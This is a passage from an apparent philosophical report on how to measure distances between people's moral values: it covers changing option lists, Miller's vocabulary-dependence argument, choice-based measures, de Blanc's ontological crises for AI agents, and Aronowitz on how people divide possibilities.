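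The other fallback is to extend every ranking to all five options. After reflection, Ana and Ben disagree about five of the ten pairs: a and b, and e with each of the others. Before reflection, they disagreed about three pairs among the original options, plus zero to four pairs that include e, depending on where each would have placed it. If both would have ranked e first, the distance was 3 and has grown to 5. If Ana would have ranked it first and Ben last, the distance was already 7 and has shrunk to 5, and hearing about e only revealed a disagreement they already had.

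Nobody asked Ana and Ben about e at the time, so we have to decide how to treat it in their earlier rankings. We could treat e as an option they couldn't compare with the rest. Under the rule that Cook and colleagues propose for such options, a pair that neither person can compare adds nothing to the distance, so Ana and Ben count as agreeing about e, and the distance between them grows from 3 to 5. The same rule puts Ana 2 points from her own earlier ranking, although she hasn't reversed any opinion. It seems safer to report the whole range of possible earlier distances, from 3 to 7, and to claim that the distance has shrunk or grown only if the later one falls outside that range.

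Comparing only shared options avoids this guesswork, but it can violate the triangle inequality when people's lists differ. If Ana and Ben had heard only of a and b, and Hugo only of b and c, Hugo would be at distance 0 from both, as he was when we ignored ties, even if Ana and Ben disagreed with each other. The same problem arises when we track one person over time. Suppose a woman with four options replaces one of them every year and never reverses a comparison. Each yearly distance is 0, but after four years none of her original options remain, so we can't measure how far her values have moved from where they started.

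### Concepts that split or merge

Suppose a man thinks a wife's adultery is very wrong, scoring it 1, and a husband's is a minor fault, scoring it 0.2. He later comes to see both simply as infidelity, which he scores 0.6. If we average his old scores to fit his new list, we also get 0.6, so the distance is zero even though he has given up a double standard. On the older, finer list, each score changed by 0.4.

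This suggests describing both value states with a list that keeps every distinction either of them makes. When a concept splits, we copy the old judgement to each part and divide its weight between them so that it doesn't count twice, just as near-duplicate options or versions of one moral theory shouldn't. Copying the judgement is still a guess, because a woman who used to say that lying is wrong may never have thought about lying to a murderer, and it isn't clear that her old judgement covered it.

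### Miller's argument

A finer list doesn't help when two lists already make the same distinctions. The best-known example comes from the philosophy of science. Karl Popper held that one false theory can be closer to the truth than another, and the logician Pavel Tichý proposed measuring that closeness by counting errors. In the 1970s David Miller objected that the count depends on the vocabulary used to state the theories.

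The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument with an example about the weather. Suppose it is hot, rainy and windy. We can describe the weather with those three words or with "hot", "hot if and only if rainy" and "hot if and only if windy". An "if and only if" sentence is true when both halves are true or both are false.

| | Hot | Rainy | Windy | Errors | Hot if and only if rainy | Hot if and only if windy | Errors, new list |
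|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | yes | yes | yes | 0 | yes | yes | 0 |
| Report A | no | yes | yes | 1 | no | no | 3 |
| Report B | no | no | yes | 2 | yes | no | 2 |
| Report C | no | no | no | 3 | yes | yes | 1 |

The new list also includes "hot", so each report's mistake about the heat counts on both lists. Report A is closest to the truth on the original list and furthest from it on the new one. Neither list is logically more basic than the other. If we start with the new sentences, "rainy" becomes the complicated one, because it is true exactly when "hot" and "hot if and only if rainy" have the same truth value.

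Unlike the weather sentences, their moral counterparts don't look contrived. Rosa thinks it is fine to eat dogs, pigs and cows. Ivan eats pigs and cows but thinks eating dogs is wrong. Lucy thinks eating any of them is wrong. We could record each person's verdict on each animal, or record their verdict on dogs and whether they think pigs and cows each deserve the same one.

| | Dogs | Pigs | Cows | Differences from Rosa | Pigs same as dogs? | Cows same as dogs? | Differences, new list |
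|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | fine | fine | fine | 0 | yes | yes | 0 |
| Ivan | wrong | fine | fine | 1 | no | no | 3 |
| Lucy | wrong | wrong | wrong | 3 | yes | yes | 1 |

Both counts are Hamming distances, with one point for each difference. Suppose Ivan reads about pig farming and comes to share Lucy's view. His distance from Rosa rises from 1 to 3 when measured by verdicts, but falls from 3 to 1 when measured by comparisons, because he now agrees with her that species makes no difference here. "These two cases deserve the same verdict" is one of the most common moral judgements, and demands for equal treatment usually take this form.

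If we pool the lists and count all three verdicts and all three comparisons between pairs of animals, Ivan and Lucy are both 3 from Rosa. If we count every sentence that could be built from the verdicts, any two people who differ at all are equally far apart, so the distance is a multiple of the discrete metric. There are eight possible positions, and each sentence is true in some set of them, which gives 2⁸ = 256 sentences that differ in meaning. For any two different positions, exactly half of these sentences are true in one and false in the other.

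The reversal also affects groups. If Rosa, Ivan and Lucy vote on the three verdicts, the majority holds that eating dogs is wrong and eating pigs and cows is fine, which is Ivan's position. If they vote on the new list, the majority holds that eating dogs is wrong and that pigs and cows deserve the same verdict as dogs, which is Lucy's position. Cariani, Pauly and Snyder (2008), in *Decision framing in judgment aggregation*, argue that a voting rule should give the same result in every equivalent vocabulary. Reasonable rules that do this exist, but they have unwelcome consequences, such as failing to treat all voters alike. One way to avoid these consequences is to let the group leave some questions open.

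### What the reversal leaves intact

Miller's argument is a bigger problem for claims about narrowing than for claims about settling. Translating a finite list of sentences into an equivalent list changes only the metric, and settling on such a list doesn't depend on the metric.

Miller (1975), in *The accuracy of predictions*, extended the argument to numerical theories, and Fitelson (2011), in *Accuracy, Language Dependence and Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, gives a worked example. Two quantities x and y have true values 0 and 1. One theory predicts 0.15 and 1.225, and its rival predicts 0.1 and 1, so the rival is closer to the truth on both. If we instead describe the same facts with y − 2x and 2y − 3x, the true values are 1 and 2. The first theory then predicts 0.925 and 2, and the rival predicts 0.8 and 1.7, so the first theory is closer on both.

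Weights on two values could be restated in the same way. But this translation stretches or shrinks straight-line distances by a factor of at most about 4.2, so the old and new distances are bilipschitz equivalent, and the same gaps go to zero under both.

Eyre (2023), in *Resolution of the Miller-Popper paradox*, looks for a solution in the errors that affect every observation and prediction. A standard way to use such errors is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures differences relative to how much the quantities vary and vary together. It stays the same under any linear translation. For moral views, we could replace measurement error with variation across a population. This removes the dependence on vocabulary, but the distance between two people would then change whenever the opinions of others in the population did.

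Barnes's *The language dependence of accuracy* accepts Miller's result for numerical theories and proposes comparing theories by the soundness of the measurements behind them. The equivalent for moral views would be to ask how carefully someone had reflected on them. That may be a better question, but answering it wouldn't tell us how far apart two people's views are.

### Are some concepts privileged?

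The most direct reply to Miller is that some words pick out real features of the world and others are artificial combinations. The philosopher David Armstrong thought we would learn from developed science which properties are genuine. Physics may eventually settle this for matter, but ethics has no comparable authority. People disagree about whether verdicts or comparisons are more basic, and someone who thinks morality begins with treating like cases alike will start from the comparisons. We would have to settle part of this disagreement before measuring it if we privileged one list.

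Tichý instead denied that the two vocabularies express the same propositions, because he held that a possibility is partly defined by which other possibilities are next to it. Raclavský, in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude*, defends him by comparing vocabularies to units of length. If one person measures in metres and another in yards, we don't expect their figures to match until we convert them. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because Miller's translation changes which of two objects is further away, whereas converting metres to yards multiplies every distance by the same factor and so preserves their order.

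Miller was not persuaded, and replied in *Not Much Has Changed. A Rejoinder to Raclavský* (2008). In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Miller and Taliga point out that mathematicians can build the theory of orderings from either "less than" or "less than or equal to", and that they treat the two versions as interchangeable.

Miller and Taliga seem right about theories, but Tichý's reply works better for people's values. Suppose a film convinces Rosa that eating dogs is wrong. If she thinks case by case, she changes that one verdict and ends up agreeing with Ivan. If she thinks in comparisons, she keeps her belief that the animals deserve the same verdict and ends up agreeing with Lucy. Either way, she has made the smallest change in her own terms. Her vocabulary therefore helps predict how her values will change next, which is a reason to include it in her value state.

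We could measure each person's changes in her own moral vocabulary. This would help us measure the length of a trajectory, but not the distance between two people with different vocabularies, because it gives no common scale for comparing them.

### Choices instead of sentences

People who describe their values differently may still do the same things, so one option is to measure differences in what they choose. Suppose Rosa, Ivan and Lucy eat at restaurants where 1% of the dishes contain dog and the rest contain pork or beef. If we pick a dish at random and ask whether each person is willing to eat it, Rosa and Ivan differ 1% of the time and Rosa and Lucy always differ. Restating their views as comparisons doesn't change these figures.

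If the set of choices is fixed, this reply defeats Miller's argument. But making a comparison can itself be a choice. A court might have to decide whether a law that protects dogs but not pigs is arbitrary. Rosa and Lucy would rule that it is, and Ivan that it isn't. If most of the decisions we count are rulings of this kind, Lucy is closer to Rosa than Ivan is. The dispute about vocabulary then becomes a dispute about which decisions to count and how much weight to give each.

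That is still some progress, because which decisions people will face is sometimes a matter of fact. For restaurant owners planning a menu, the first measure is clearly the right one. But choices leave out people's reasons, and a list of choices has to describe the available options, so changes in how people understand the world still affect it.

### Rankings that hold in every vocabulary

A more cautious reply is to count one person as closer than another only if the ranking holds in every reasonable vocabulary. In both lists for Rosa, Ivan and Lucy, someone who objects only to eating pigs differs from Rosa on one sentence, and someone who objects to eating dogs and pigs differs from her on two. So the first person is closer to Rosa on either list.

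This result no longer holds if we add a third list, which records the verdict on pigs and whether dogs and cows deserve the same one. The person who objects only to eating pigs now differs from Rosa on all three sentences, while the other person still differs on two. A fourth list that starts from cows is just as natural. No strict ranking of distances from Rosa holds across all four lists.

If every equivalent vocabulary counts, the result is general, since suitable redefinitions can put any false theory as far from the truth as any other. Raclavský, who notes this, takes it to show that Miller's demand is absurd. It also shows that this cautious reply depends entirely on which vocabularies count as "reasonable". The reply is a useful check on robustness if there is a short list of admissible vocabularies, but without one we can say only whether two people agree completely.

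### When the picture of the world changes

Anyone can translate exactly between the two vocabularies in Miller's examples, but a person who adopts a new picture of the world may have no exact translation from the old one. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent that aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms at all. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is an agent's model of what exists.

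He proposes translating the agent's utility function with a map φ from situations in the new model to situations in the old one. The map can be uncertain. If a new situation corresponds to one old situation with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3, its utility is the average of the two old utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

To find φ, De Blanc also uses a map in the other direction and looks for the pair of maps that makes each model's predictions match the other's as closely as possible. For example, the agent translates a situation from the new model into the old one, predicts an action's effect there, and translates the result back. The result should match the new model's direct prediction, and both models should also predict the same observations. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence and minimises the total.

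De Blanc's test case is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. The agent can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to be at the right end. It then learns that there are five cells. His program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. The best result from ten runs matched the ends with the ends, and matched the new middle cell with the old second cell at 0.503 and the old third cell at 0.496. The right end therefore keeps a utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, as one would hope.

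The answer is less obvious for other goals. If the agent had wanted to be in the second cell from the left, the same map would give the new middle cell a utility of about 0.5, although the agent's original goal doesn't imply that being there is half as good. The program also found several local optima, which are maps that no small change improves, so its answer can depend on where it starts. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models, and assumes that the agent's senses and possible actions stay the same. Using another measure of mismatch, or giving more weight to situations that arise often, could produce a different map.

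We could measure moral change by using this kind of translation to express a person's old values in her new model of the world, then counting only the remaining difference as a change in values. But suppose a fishmonger who cares about the size of her catch learns that fish feel pain, and begins to care whether they are stunned first. Her old model had one situation, "fish caught", which her new model splits into two, depending on whether the fish are stunned. If both correspond to the old one, the translation gives them the same utility, so her new concern counts entirely as a change in values. She might reply that she always cared about suffering and has only learned where it occurs. We can't tell which description is right from the structure of the two models.

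Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove in *Natural Latents* that, under certain conditions, one agent's concepts are guaranteed to be a function of another's, so anyone who knows how the second agent describes a situation can work out how the first would. The result still holds approximately when the conditions are only approximately met. But they assume that both agents already make the same predictions about what they will observe. The result could help translate concepts such as "pig" or "temperature", but it is less clear that it helps with "cruel" or "unfair", since people can make all the same predictions and still disagree about what is cruel.

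### The questions people ask themselves

So far, a change in concepts has been an obstacle to measuring values. Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that the way people divide up possibilities is part of what they value. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha sincerely rejects the rule against mixing meat and dairy, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself, "Should I have meat or dairy?" If she asked instead whether to have something spicy, she might eat a different lunch.

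Aronowitz uses "state space" more narrowly than this report has so far, to mean the way an agent divides situations and actions into units for planning. A designer could in principle work out the best division for an agent from its goals and expectations. But human divisions also come from habit, language and surroundings, so they carry information about a person's values that is missing from the person's current goals. Aronowitz concludes that these divisions are part of human valuing. On this view, Masha is ambivalent, and she could resolve the conflict by changing either the questions she asks or the values she professes.

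One could object that Masha's question is only a leftover habit. Aronowitz says she knows of no experiments on whether past values persist in this way. She also limits her argument to agents with limited computing power, because in some theories of ideal choice it makes no difference how possibilities are divided. Perhaps a person who had finished reflecting perfectly would have no use for such a division. Everyone else does, and a distance that compares only professed values would not distinguish Masha from a lifelong atheist with the same opinions.

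We can measure the difference between two divisions of the same options by the share of pairs that one groups together and the other separates. Suppose lunch could be beef stew, a spicy chicken curry, cheese lasagne or a spicy paneer curry. Masha groups the stew with the chicken curry, and the lasagne with the paneer curry. Her friend, who groups by spiciness, puts the stew with the lasagne and the two curries together. They differ on four of the six pairs, so their distance is about 0.67. This is a metric on divisions of a fixed list, because each division classifies every pair as together or separate, and the distance is the share of pairs classified differently.

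Adding this number to a distance between professed values would require a conversion rate between the two, and it is hard to see how to choose one. For lunch, we could count how often the two friends' questions lead them to different dishes. But in larger decisions, a person's questions also determine which options occur to her, so two people with different questions may not share a list of options to compare.
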